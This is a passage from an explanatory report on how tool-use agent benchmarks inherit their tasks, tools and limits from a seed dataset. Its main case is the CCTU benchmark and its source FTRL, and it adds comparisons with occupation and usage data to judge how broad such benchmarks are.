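# What Tool-Use Benchmarks Inherit from a Single Source Dataset

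## What is a tool-use benchmark, and what does it mean to build one from a single source?

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well a *tool-use agent* gets things done. A tool-use agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions (tools) and reading what they return, often over many steps. One tool might look up a fact, and another might cancel an airline booking. Researchers use the scores to compare models and follow progress, and they publish new benchmarks of this kind at a growing rate. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests of language models and found that the share that test agents rose from 9.0% in January–August 2024 to 28.3% in the same months of 2026.

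Benchmark developers often start from existing material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences up to 2024. It found that 42.6% reused data from an existing benchmark and 7.7% took their tasks only from another benchmark. There are good reasons to do this, but choices made for one purpose then continue to shape results that other people use for a different purpose.

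### One test case from start to finish

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, built from an older dataset, that tests tool use under added rules. In one example, the request is for the total wattage of a GE induction cooktop and a Bosch induction range. The agent uses one of its tools to retrieve the product specifications, first for the cooktop, which is 9,700 W, and then for the range, which is 5,000 W. It adds the two and replies that the total is 14,700 W. The scoring program already has both look-up results and compares them with the tool's replies to check whether the agent found each figure. It also checks the added rules, which here include a limit of two tool calls.

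A *test case* is one scored task, consisting of a request, the available tools and a rule for deciding success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe agent benchmarks in general the same way. The agent receives a task, acts for several rounds with a given set of tools, and produces an outcome, which a program compares with the correct one.

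The tools, together with the data they read or change, make up the *environment*. For the appliance question, it can be little more than a function and two stored numbers. Other environments are much larger. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, includes a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 12 tools. A typical check there compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The agent passes if the two match, whatever steps it took.

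The rule for deciding success deserves as much attention as the request, because later authors may reuse both, and any scoring errors carry over. Zhu and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs task validity, meaning that only an agent with the skill in question should be able to solve the task, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass should indicate success. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, they found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counted an empty response as correct. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) audited 496 runs on four widely used tool-use benchmarks and found 92 disagreements between the automatic scoring and human reviewers.

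### Three ways to inherit

The appliance question in CCTU comes from FTRL, a dataset for training and testing tool-use agents. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced FTRL a year before CCTU, in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*. FTRL is CCTU's *seed dataset*, the existing dataset from which a new benchmark takes its requests, tools or environments. CCTU is a *derived benchmark*, a benchmark made by rewriting, extending or recombining a seed dataset.

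*Provenance* is the record of where a benchmark's material came from and what was done to it at each step. The appliance question has a long record. People wrote the FTRL requests by hand, and the language model GPT-4o helped build the tools. Another model, Qwen3-32B, added the rules for CCTU. It first limited the agent to a single tool call, which made the task impossible, and a human reviewer raised the limit to two. None of this is visible in the finished case. Provenance also matters for new material. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that 960 of its 1,490 task instances came from outside submissions and the other 530 were commissioned.

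What exactly passes from seed to derived benchmark varies, and there are three main forms.

Authors can reuse the requests. CCTU keeps FTRL's 200 test questions and adds rules about how the agent may go about answering them. A benchmark that reuses requests also inherits their subjects, their wording and, unless someone writes more, their number. It usually inherits the tools too, since a question about induction cooktops is of little use without a tool that provides information about them.

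Authors can instead keep the tools and environments and write new requests for them. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this for τ^c-Bench, generating new tasks for the same simulated airline, shop and phone company that τ²-Bench uses. Memorising the old tasks gives an agent little advantage on the new ones. But every new task still has to be something the existing tools can do. If the airline has no tool for booking a hotel, new tasks can't test hotel booking.

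Authors can also reuse the generation procedure, as when the pipeline that produced FTRL's 2,215 training cases also produced its 200 test cases. This form of reuse is the hardest to spot, because two datasets from one pipeline may share no questions or tools, so a search for duplicates finds nothing. They can still be alike, because the procedure determines which kinds of task are possible. The FTRL pipeline uses four patterns, based on whether a request contains one sub-question or several and whether later sub-questions depend on earlier answers. A new test split from that pipeline would follow the same four patterns, and would probably share phrasing and tool design that come from the model used to help build it.

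In practice, benchmarks mix these forms, so saying which parts of a benchmark are new is more informative than calling all of it "new" or "reused".

### Why authors build on one source

The most obvious reason to build from an existing dataset is that making tasks by hand takes a lot of work. According to Keren and colleagues, a single customer-service task requires someone to write the user's instructions, set up the environment, work out the correct sequence of tool calls, and verify that the intended end state is consistent and that an agent can reach it. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the task. Starting from a dataset that others have already used and corrected saves much of this work.

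Working tools are also scarce. Tests that call live web services break when a service goes down or limits the number of requests. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason for running all of FTRL's tools locally, as ordinary code. StableToolBench, a derived benchmark, exists largely because of the same problem. According to *ParaTool* (2026), it keeps the tasks and tools of the earlier ToolBench but adds a virtual server that stores past replies and simulates the rest, so that different laboratories can run the same test under the same conditions.

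A source dataset can also supply the correct answers that a benchmark needs for reliable scoring. CCTU gives this as a reason for choosing FTRL, in which each case already lists its sub-questions, the tools it needs and the expected results. This made it possible to concentrate on the added rules.

A shared source also makes comparison easier. If two benchmarks use the same environments and differ only in their tasks, a gap between an agent's two scores is evidence about the tasks. For much the same reason, Bean and colleagues recommend that authors who adapt a dataset report results on both the old and new versions.

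They nonetheless advise making new datasets where possible, because reuse gives authors less control over what they measure and makes it more likely that a model saw the material during training. One of their examples shows how a source can limit a test without anyone intending it. AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper. A benchmark that reuses these questions will provide little evidence of how well a language model handles larger numbers.

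Convenience also affects which subjects have a usable source at all. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market and concluded that effort goes disproportionately to areas where instructions are easy to state and results are easy to verify. A seed dataset with working tools and known answers is likely to come from one of those areas.

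### What a score is supposed to be about

People use a benchmark to estimate how a system would perform beyond the items tested, on a *target population* of tasks. This is the full range of tasks at their real frequencies, such as all the requests a travel company's customers send in a year or everything people ask of office assistants. Bean and colleagues treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In their review, 12.3% of benchmarks drew items only from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined range of tasks.

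A convenient sample can go wrong in two ways. It may contain a kind of task too often or too seldom, but anyone who knows the real frequencies can correct this by weighting each kind accordingly. The much worse problem is that it may exclude a kind of task entirely. The *support* of a benchmark is the set of kinds of task that can appear in it. The benchmark never tests kinds outside its support, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

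Suppose that 30% of a company's requests are of kinds a benchmark doesn't cover, and that the agent succeeds on 80% of the rest, correctly weighted. Those successes make up 56% of all requests. The agent's true success rate could then be anywhere from 56%, if it fails at everything the benchmark leaves out, to 86%, if it never fails there. Adding a thousand more cases of the kinds already covered would make the 80% estimate more precise but leave this range about as wide.

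### Three meanings of "domain"

Authors usually describe a benchmark's breadth by counting its domains, but "domain" has at least three meanings in this literature, and authors seldom say which one they intend.

The word "domain" can mean a *topic domain*, the subject matter of a request. Ye and colleagues use it this way when they say that CCTU spans 28 domains, including politics, sports, culture and tourism. It can also mean an *environment*. The three domains of τ²-Bench are retail, airline and telecom, and each is a working system with its own database, tools and company policy. Finally, it can mean a *work domain*, an occupational field such as law or management. Wang and colleagues use this sense and take their categories from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, makes a related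 distinction between fields of work and the settings in which an agent operates, such as a web browser, a desktop or a phone. The same setting can serve many fields. The survey also points out that the source of a benchmark's tasks determines how the tasks are built, which is separate from what work they cover.

The confusion does most harm when readers mistake a count of topics for a count of activities. Besides the appliance question, the examples in the CCTU paper include one about who won Egypt's December 2023 presidential election and one about which two countries agreed in March 2023 to trade in their own currencies. These questions cover household goods, politics and trade, but in each one the agent just looks up a stored fact. A suite could cover all 28 topics with look-up tools alone and never require the agent to change a record, send a message or undo a mistake. The simulated airline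 in τ²-Bench has a single topic, but six of its tools read records and six alter them. The look-up suite would cover 28 times as many topics, but it wouldn't test whether an agent can rebook passengers.

Suppose an agent passes 60 of the 100 cases in a derived benchmark. If the scoring is sound, the result needs little defence as a statement about those 100 cases. "This agent is good at looking things up" is a broader claim, because it also covers requests and tools that aren't in the benchmark. "Agents fail at four office tasks in ten" is much broader still, because it includes work that the seed dataset may not cover at all. Social scientists call this issue external validity, which *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines, for AI evaluation too, as the extent to which findings generalise to different populations, settings and times. For a benchmark built on one source, the question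 is which conclusions drawn from that source also hold for the target population.

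## What did CCTU inherit from its source dataset?

Ye and colleagues created FTRL to train language models to use tools better through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that go well. For this they needed tools that never go offline and a way to score each step automatically. CCTU reuses the 200 cases they set aside to test how well the training had worked. Four of CCTU's six authors had also worked on FTRL. CCTU came out in March 2026, four months before the FTRL paper appeared in conference proceedings.

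### How FTRL makes tools from questions

FTRL started with questions and used a five-stage pipeline to make tools that fit them, whereas most software tools exist before people make requests of them.

The first is scenario decomposition, in which people write questions that break down into sub-questions with known answers. Each question belongs to one of four types. A *single-hop* question has one sub-question. A *parallel single-hop* question has several sub-questions that the agent can answer in any order, like the wattages of the two appliances. In a *multi-hop* question, each sub-question after the first depends on the answer to the one before it. A *parallel multi-hop* question mixes dependent and independent sub-questions.

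The next step is document generation. For each sub-question, GPT-4o writes a description of a tool that could answer it, including the tool's name, purpose and parameters (the inputs that an agent fills in). The parameters come from the sub-question. In one example from GPT-4o's instructions, the question "Which forest is near Mount Everest?" leads to a tool named nearby_forest_locator, which requires the name of a landmark and has optional fields for things like the search radius and the type of forest.

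This produces one tool per sub-question, and many of them overlap. In the third stage, function integration, GPT-4o merges tools that do the same job, which is why the appliance question has only one look-up tool for its two look-ups.

The fourth stage, complexity scaling, makes the tools harder to use. GPT-4o broadens each tool's purpose, adds parameters, and replaces simple inputs such as text with structured ones such as lists. The pipeline also adds tools that the question doesn't need, so the agent has to choose which to use.

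In the last stage, local deployment, GPT-4o turns each description into a working Python function. It receives the description, the sub-questions and their correct answers, with instructions that the function must return text containing the known answer. It may make up other return values where necessary. GPT-4o is finally prompted to write a function call that would solve the sub-question using only details from the question.

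A tool like nearby_forest_locator is a short program written by someone who already knew the answer, and it doesn't consult a map. This has advantages, since the program gives the same reply every time and a scorer knows exactly which reply to look for. But it may behave like a real service only when the agent's inputs are close to what GPT-4o expected.

An example in the FTRL paper suggests how closely a model's inputs have to match what the tool expects. The question asks who succeeded Emir Nawaf Al-Ahmad Al-Jaber Al-Sabah of Kuwait after his death in December 2023. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, picked the right tool and entered the right role, date and country. But it left "Emir" out of the name and filled in an optional field for the level of government, and the tool found no successor. After FTRL training, the same model included "Emir", left the optional field empty and got the answer.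 Ye and colleagues attribute the first failure to the model's poor reading of the question. But a real reference service would probably have found the successor with either set of inputs, so some of the difficulty seems to come from the tool itself.

### How CCTU adds rules

The rules in CCTU, which Ye and colleagues call constraints, fall into 12 types in four groups.

| Group | Types of constraint | What happens after a violation |
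|---|---|---|
| Resource | Number of rounds; total number of tool calls; number of calls to a particular tool | The task ends, the extra calls have no effect, or the tool becomes unavailable |
| Behaviour | Tools that must come before others; tools that must run together; number of simultaneous calls | The system rejects or ignores the call, or the agent can't finish yet |
| Toolset | Only the listed tools and parameters; all required parameters; correct parameter types | The call fails |
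| Response | Length; format; content | The agent must write its answer again |

The three toolset constraints were present in FTRL because they follow from the tool descriptions. CCTU checks them explicitly, but only the other nine constraint types are new.

An automated workflow, run mostly by Qwen3-32B, adds the new constraints. Rules invented by a model can easily make a task impossible, so the workflow first produces one correct solution to each case. Qwen3-32B tries the case repeatedly until it has solved every sub-question. Unlike a tested agent, it is given a list of the sub-questions still unsolved and the code of the tools. The solution may include false starts, which Ye and colleagues keep deliberately to allow more varied constraints.

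The workflow then goes through the nine new types one at a time and gives each a 50% chance of inclusion. The structure of the question rules some out. For example, a question with one sub-question has no steps to order, so it can't receive an ordering constraint.

| Structural type | Cases | Average sub-questions | Average tools | New constraint types that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 50 | 1.00 | 7.96 | 6 |
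| Parallel single-hop | 50 | 2.02 | 7.48 | 8 |
| Multi-hop | 50 | 5.72 | 10.34 | 7 |
| Parallel multi-hop | 50 | 7.66 | 11.26 | 9 |

These rules largely explain why CCTU cases average seven constraint types. An average of 7.5 new types can apply across the four structures, and each has a 50% chance of being added, so a case gains 3.75 on average. The three toolset constraints bring the total to 6.75. The source dataset also limits where the new constraints can go, since only the 100 multi-hop and parallel multi-hop cases can test whether an agent calls tools in a required order.

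After adding constraints, the model looks for contradictions and goes back a step if it finds any. It then writes a short background for the task and combines it with the constraints in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request.

The model also writes code to check each constraint. For a limit on tool calls, it only extracts the number from the text. For a rule about the format or content of the answer, it writes a Python function. The code runs after every step the agent takes. If the agent breaks a rule, it gets a message describing the violation and usually has a chance to correct itself.

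Finally, six graduate students in computer science spent three weeks reviewing the cases and the checking code. A case was finished only when two reviewers in a row found nothing wrong. They revised the instructions of 44 cases and the code of 54. One case required the answer to be only a JSON object (a standard data format) and also to end with a full stop, which is impossible. Another required at least three rounds for a question that needed a single look-up, and a reviewer changed this to at most three. Some of the code was too strict. For example, a check for Markdown formatting required a heading, a list and emphasised text, when any one of them should have been enough.

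All the problems that Ye and colleagues report from this review concern the added constraints or the code that checks them. They describe no separate check of FTRL's answers or tools. The reference solutions provide some assurance, because they show that a model could find a solution to each original question, though that model could read the tool code.

### One question in both datasets

One case can be traced from FTRL to CCTU because both papers print the same question, "Where did clashes occur between Palestinians and Israeli police on April 5, 2023?" In both datasets, the agent needs a tool named event_locator, and the tool's successful reply names the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

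CCTU adds the system prompt and the constraints, including a limit on tool calls. Ye and colleagues show how this affected Kimi K2.5, which can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before acting. Without thinking, it searched for events in "Israel", found nothing, tried "Palestine" and got the answer. With thinking, it reasoned that Jerusalem was a likely place for clashes, searched there, found nothing, tried the West Bank, and ran out of tool calls.

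Ye and colleagues classify this as overthinking, because the model relied on its own knowledge to guess a specific place. The guess was correct, since the Al-Aqsa Mosque is in Jerusalem, but the tool had no matching entry. The model failed because of both the limit on calls, which CCTU added, and the narrow matching, which came with the tool. A reader who sees only the score would probably attribute the failure to the call limit.

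Another of their examples has a more serious problem. The question asks what type of vehicles the European Parliament voted to ban from sale from 2035. Claude Opus 4.6 called the right tool and left an optional field, vehicle_type, empty. The tool returned no results, and it returned the vote only after the model entered "combustion engine", the answer to the question. An agent therefore has to know the answer before it can look it up. The final prompt in FTRL's pipeline, which allows only details from the question, should have caught this. This is also a failure of task validity, which adding constraints cannot fix.

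These examples show that CCTU inherited more than subjects and numbers. They can't show how common such tools are, because they are only a handful of 200 cases, chosen for the paper to illustrate how models fail.

### What stayed the same

A CCTU case has eight parts. Six come from FTRL: the question, the tool descriptions, the tools' code, the structural type, the final answer and the list of look-up results that the agent must obtain. The other two, the system prompt and the code that checks constraints, are new.

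The CCTU paper prints only one case at length. In it, the agent has to decide which is older, the invention of the telephone or a monument that the question describes indirectly. The agent identifies the monument by starting from "the philosopher famous for his allegory" and looking up Plato, Athens, democracy, Benjamin Franklin, Pennsylvania and the Liberty Bell. It then compares the bell's date, 1752, with the telephone's, 1876. The case provides 13 tools, and the agent needs seven of them.

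CCTU surrounds this question with a page or two of instructions. The agent is given the role of a specialist in historical chronology and has 20 rounds. It may call the tool that identifies philosophers only once, before any call to the tool for biographical information, and must end its answer with a full stop. None of this changes how the agent reaches the answer. Many politicians have introduced democratic reforms, but the agent arrives at Franklin because a tool written for FTRL returns his name. The agent must also treat its own knowledge as unverified and rely only on what the tools return, so whatever GPT-4o wrote into those tools counts as true.

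CCTU also keeps FTRL's 200 cases, with 50 of each structural type and the same average of 9.26 tools per case. Based on the averages in the table above, the cases contain 820 sub-questions in total. Most of the prompt length is inherited too. Ye and colleagues give CCTU's average as 4,754 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 3,864 for FTRL, so everything CCTU added accounts for about 890 tokens, or 19% of its average prompt.

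CCTU inherited the subjects of its source questions and the period they cover. The two papers together print six questions about dated news events, all from 2023: the clashes, the vehicle ban, the Kuwaiti succession, a currency agreement, and elections in Egypt and Serbia. Six examples are too few to describe the whole dataset, but they suggest that its news questions come from a narrow period.

### What the 28 domains classify

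Ye and colleagues sorted the finished cases into 28 topic domains to show the dataset's diversity, but they don't explain how they assigned the labels. The range of topics comes from FTRL because the questions do.

Nothing in either paper suggests that the 28 categories guided the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues aimed for broad coverage when they wrote the FTRL questions, but the plan they describe is based on the four structures, not a list of subjects. The 200 questions average about seven per category. A question that leads from Plato to the Liberty Bell could reasonably belong to philosophy, politics or history, so the exact count depends on how the categories are drawn.

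The labels don't show whether any of the tools change stored data or all of them only return information. All 13 tools named in the CCTU paper's examples retrieve or identify something. They include event_locator, monument_locator, academic_paper_finder and satellite_info_retriever. The paper mentions updating data and obtaining authorisation when it describes its constraint types, but as illustrations rather than test cases.

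Thirteen is a small sample, since 200 cases averaging 9.26 tools each contain about 1,850 tool entries, some of them probably repeated. The released data includes every tool's code, so searching it for functions that alter stored information would give a definite answer. There is good reason to expect few or none, because FTRL creates a tool to answer a sub-question whose answer is already known. The scorer checks whether the tool's reply contains that answer and has no database to inspect afterwards. Even if an extra tool from the complexity-scaling stage did change a record, the scorer could not check whether the agent had changed it correctly.

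### How CCTU scores an agent

CCTU has two metrics, and both are all-or-nothing for each case. The *solve rate* (SR) is the share of cases in which the agent solves every sub-question and satisfies every constraint, including constraints that it first violated and then corrected. The *perfect solve rate* (PSR) is the share in which it solves every sub-question and never violates a constraint at all. With N cases:

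SR = (number of cases with all sub-questions solved and all constraints satisfied, at once or after correction) / N

PSR = (number of cases with all sub-questions solved and all constraints satisfied from the start) / N

Every case that counts towards PSR also counts towards SR, so PSR can never exceed SR. The difference between them is the share of cases in which the agent succeeded only by responding to feedback.

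FTRL's scoring is more lenient than CCTU's because it gives partial credit. An agent that finds seven of the eight results in the monument question gets 87.5% for completeness under FTRL and zero under CCTU. In both benchmarks, a sub-question is solved when a tool has returned the expected result.

Both of CCTU's formulas omit the correctness of the final answer, as do the metrics that Ye and colleagues use for the FTRL test set. An agent could retrieve the dates 1752 and 1876, wrongly conclude that the telephone is older, and still pass. This mistake is probably rare for a strong model, but the metrics still measure retrieval under constraints more directly than they measure whether the user gets the right answer.

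### Scores in March 2026

Ye and colleagues tested nine models, each with and without thinking, and ran every test three times. The table gives the averages in per cent.

| Model | SR, thinking | PSR, thinking | SR, no thinking | PSR, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.50 | 18.17 | 20.33 | 16.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.83 | 16.50 | 18.17 | 14.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.17 | 14.83 | 34.50 | 15.50 |
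| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.33 | 14.83 | 18.17 | 10.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.83 | 10.67 | 21.33 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.33 | 10.50 | 19.00 | 10.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.00 | 9.00 | 17.00 | 6.50 |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.83 | 8.17 | 11.50 | 8.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.33 | 7.67 | 22.67 | 10.67 |

The best perfect solve rate was 18.17%, or about 36 of the 200 cases, and the best solve rate was 34.50%, or 69 cases. These figures describe the models of early 2026 and are a poor guide to what later models can do.

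Different models ranked first on the two metrics. GPT-5.2 violated fewer constraints than Claude Opus 4.6 but corrected a smaller share of its violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36%, the highest rate of any model, while OpenAI o3 corrected only 18.57%. Every model violated at least one constraint in more than half of the cases, most often a limit on tool calls or a rule about the content of the answer.

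The CCTU paper concludes from the low scores that models struggle to use tools under constraints. The violation rates reasonably support this, since they directly measure how often models break the constraints. The solve rates are harder to interpret because the original questions were already difficult. When Ye and colleagues tested existing models on FTRL in 2025, before any training of their own, the best model on the single-hop questions, Qwen3-32B, scored 44%. Those questions need one successful look-up and had none of CCTU's added constraints. On the same 50 questions in CCTU, the best solve rate was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

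The six-point gap suggests that much of the difficulty was already in the original questions, but it doesn't measure how much the constraints added, because the models and the scoring also differ. Running the same nine models on the original 200 questions would separate the effect of the constraints from the difficulty of the questions themselves. The CCTU paper doesn't report such a comparison.

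### The limitations that the authors acknowledge

Ye and colleagues discuss three limitations. One is that the 12 constraint types don't include everything a real system might impose, although they regard these types as common and under-explored. The other two limitations come directly from FTRL, and they argue that features of the benchmark reduce both.

CCTU acknowledges that a benchmark built on a single source may not cover all the ways people use tools, and that the characteristics of FTRL limit what CCTU contains. It argues that FTRL's coverage "partially mitigates" this limitation, because FTRL includes all combinations of sub-questions (the four structural types) and the cases span diverse domains. This argument depends on whether structure and topic are the features that make one tool-use task different from another. Variety in structure and topic would help little if an agent's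 success depends more on whether it has to change records, deal with a user who changes their mind, or work with tools that were not written for the question.

CCTU also acknowledges that 200 cases is a small number and attributes this to FTRL. It argues that the total "evaluation surface" is "substantially larger than the instance count alone suggests", because each case involves an average of seven constraint types and more than 4,700 prompt tokens. It adds that each test was run three times to make the results more reliable, and that other researchers could apply the same pipeline to other datasets. "Evaluation surface" isn't a standard statistical term, and the paper doesn't define it. The claim could mean that the benchmark checks many different things, or that its scores are as reliable as those from a larger test. The second reading would require the checks within each case, and the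 repeated runs of it, to provide nearly independent evidence.

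## How much of the work agents do can one source represent?

Ye and colleagues argue that FTRL's variety of structures and topics makes up for some of the limits of a single source. Judging that argument requires a list of the work agents might do that doesn't come from the benchmark itself. Wang and colleagues used official descriptions of occupations to compare 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the whole US labour market. CCTU isn't one of the 43, but the results show that a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its breadth.

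### Mapping tasks to occupations

The top level of O\*NET, the US database of occupations, divides all work into 23 job families, such as management, legal work and construction. Wang and colleagues used these families as their work domains. They also built a list of skills from the activities O\*NET records across occupations. The list has 41 entries at its finest level, such as "getting information".

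The language model GPT-5 read each benchmark task together with these lists and picked every category that applied. Coverage is the share of categories that received at least one task:

coverage = (categories with at least one task) / (all categories in the list)

The paper defines coverage for paths through the full hierarchy of families, occupations and tasks. But every work-domain percentage it reports for a benchmark is a multiple of 1/23, so the published figures appear to be shares of job families. For example, 47.8% is 11 of the 23 families.

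To save money, Wang and colleagues labelled only part of the larger benchmarks. They worked in batches of five tasks and stopped when further batches added little coverage, ending with 10,288 labelled tasks in all. Two very large benchmarks, WorkArena and WebShop, contributed 300 tasks each. If those samples were random, each had a 95% chance of including a kind of task that makes up 1% of its benchmark, but only a 26% chance of including one that makes up 0.1%. The true coverage of these benchmarks could therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

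People also checked the labels, but the paper gives two different accounts of the check. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for work domains and 89.3% for skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. On either account, roughly one label in ten is open to dispute. Some tasks are hard even for people to classify, such as a request to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or computing.

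An error rate of that size would hardly affect the total number of software tasks. It matters more for coverage, because a single wrong label can add a whole job family, which raises coverage by 4.3 percentage points.

### Size and breadth

The table shows six of the benchmarks, with the number of job families worked out from the percentages.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Job families reached | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
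|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional assignments | 220 | 11 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 466 | 11 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| TheAgentCompany | Jobs in a simulated company | 175 | 7 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| WorkArena | Office tasks in a web browser | 16,833 | 6 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench | Fixes to real software | 2,294 | 3 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 12,251 | 2 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
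| All 43 benchmarks | | 72,342 | 13 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

WebShop has 56 times as many tasks as GDPval but covers only two job families, compared with GDPval's 11. Wang and colleagues shuffled each benchmark's labelled tasks 500 times and reran their stopping rule each time. For WebShop, the rule stopped after an average of 14 tasks because later ones added almost nothing new. For GDPval, it went through all 220 tasks every time.

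This is to be expected when thousands of tasks come from the same environment. The product varies between WebShop tasks, but the agent is always shopping. A derived benchmark has the same limit if it rewrites the source's requests but keeps the source's tools.

Even the whole collection covers only 13 of the 23 families. GDPval alone covers 11, so the other 42 benchmarks add just two, at least among the tasks that GPT-5 labelled. Full coverage wouldn't be a sensible goal for software agents, since the work in some families, such as construction, is mostly physical. But in some of the neglected families, most of the work is done on computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks are digital, yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples.

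The coverage figures also overstate the breadth of benchmarks, because a single example is enough to count a category as covered. Legal work accounts for 0.3% of the 19,179 examples in the comparison, or about 58, yet it adds as much to coverage as computing does. A suite of 1,000 cases, with 989 about software and one in each of 11 other families, would reach 12 families and score 52.2% on coverage, higher than GDPval. An agent that passed only the software cases would still get 98.9% overall.

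A task can also belong to a domain without resembling the work people do there. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish relevance from representativeness, and note that many benchmarks contain simplified tasks that leave out important context. High coverage is thus only weak evidence that a benchmark is broad, though a benchmark with low coverage is probably narrow.

Skill coverage looks much better, at 85.4% for all benchmarks together, but has the same weakness. Most of the effort goes to "getting information" and "working with computers", which by their estimate account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Interaction with other people is important in most jobs but gets very little attention. The look-up questions printed in the CCTU paper would mostly fall under "getting information", whichever of its 28 topics they belong to.

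### Employment as the target

Coverage shows which kinds of work are present, but a target population must also specify how common each kind is. Wang and colleagues use employment shares for this. They put computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of US employment, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives 3.4%. Their figure may be higher because they also calculate employment in digital work alone, which would give computing a larger share. Both figures are far below computing's share of benchmark tasks.

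In the same official table, management accounts for 7.2% of jobs, architecture and engineering for 1.7%, and legal work for 0.8%. The benchmark examples under-represent management by a factor of about five, and the other two by a factor of two to three. Office and administrative support is the largest group, with 11.4% of jobs.

Employment is a reasonable target for someone studying how agents might affect the labour market, but it is a poor guide to what people ask agents to do today, because an occupation can employ millions of people who never use agents.

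### Actual use as the target

Another way to define the target is by the tools people give their agents. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. A calendar server, for instance, might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them.

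Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected public MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. An initial search found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, entries that weren't servers, and those no GitHub user had endorsed, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, starting with 12 broad groups and moving to narrower ones.

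Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice of broad group 78% of the time. They often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stein uses only the broad groups for the main results because the narrower labels are less reliable.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. Stein estimated use by counting downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Servers that mainly offered software and IT tools received 90% of those downloads. When Stein sorted the tools by occupational group to compare use with employment, computer and mathematical work accounted for 92.0% of downloads but 1.8% of the world's workforce.

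Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because an agent may never call an installed server's tools and the count excludes servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. On Smithery, which counts uses, the software share was 80%. Many popular tools also aren't tied to a particular occupation. An agent can use a browser-control tool to test a website or book a holiday, and Stein acknowledges that this method can't distinguish between these uses.

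Stein's comparison with other records of AI use shows how much the choice of data matters. The last column of the table below shows the overall success rate of a hypothetical agent that completes 80% of computer and mathematical tasks and 40% of all other tasks.

| Basis for the target | Computer and mathematical share | Agent's overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| World workforce | 1.8% | 41% |
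| Queries to Comet, a browser agent | 30.4% | 52% |
| Use of ChatGPT | 36.6% | 55% |
| Developers' use of Claude through its programming interface | 51.7% | 61% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | 58.0% | 63% |
| Downloads of MCP servers | 92.0% | 77% |

The agent is the same in every row, and so are its results on each kind of task. Only the target changes.

The choice of target can also reverse the verdict on whether a benchmark is broad enough. SWE-bench reaches three job families, so it looks very narrow for someone studying employment. If the target is instead the tools developers install, SWE-bench is about the field that matters most, and GDPval's breadth is much less useful. Even then, SWE-bench isn't representative of software work, since fixing reported problems is only one part of that field.

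A third way to estimate use gives different results again. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) measures how closely the descriptions of about 888,000 skill files from GitHub resemble the wording of nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. Skill files are written instructions that teach an agent to do a particular job. Among occupations, computer programmers ranked first, but management analysts were third, technical writers sixth and industrial production managers seventh. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with a measure based on conversations with Claude, where 1 would mean the same order.

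Lee and colleagues' index measures similarity of wording, so it can't supply the percentages needed to define a target population. But it suggests that people build agents for office and management work that hardly appears in the download figures. Both datasets rely heavily on GitHub, so they probably understate how much people outside software do with agents.

In Stein's data, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that only read or search accounted for about 32% over the whole period. If CCTU's tools all retrieve information, as the published examples suggest, then it doesn't cover most of what people download. What agents are used for can also change faster than a source dataset does. A collection of look-up tools would have been much closer to typical use in late 2024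 than in early 2026.

### A wide source with a small test set

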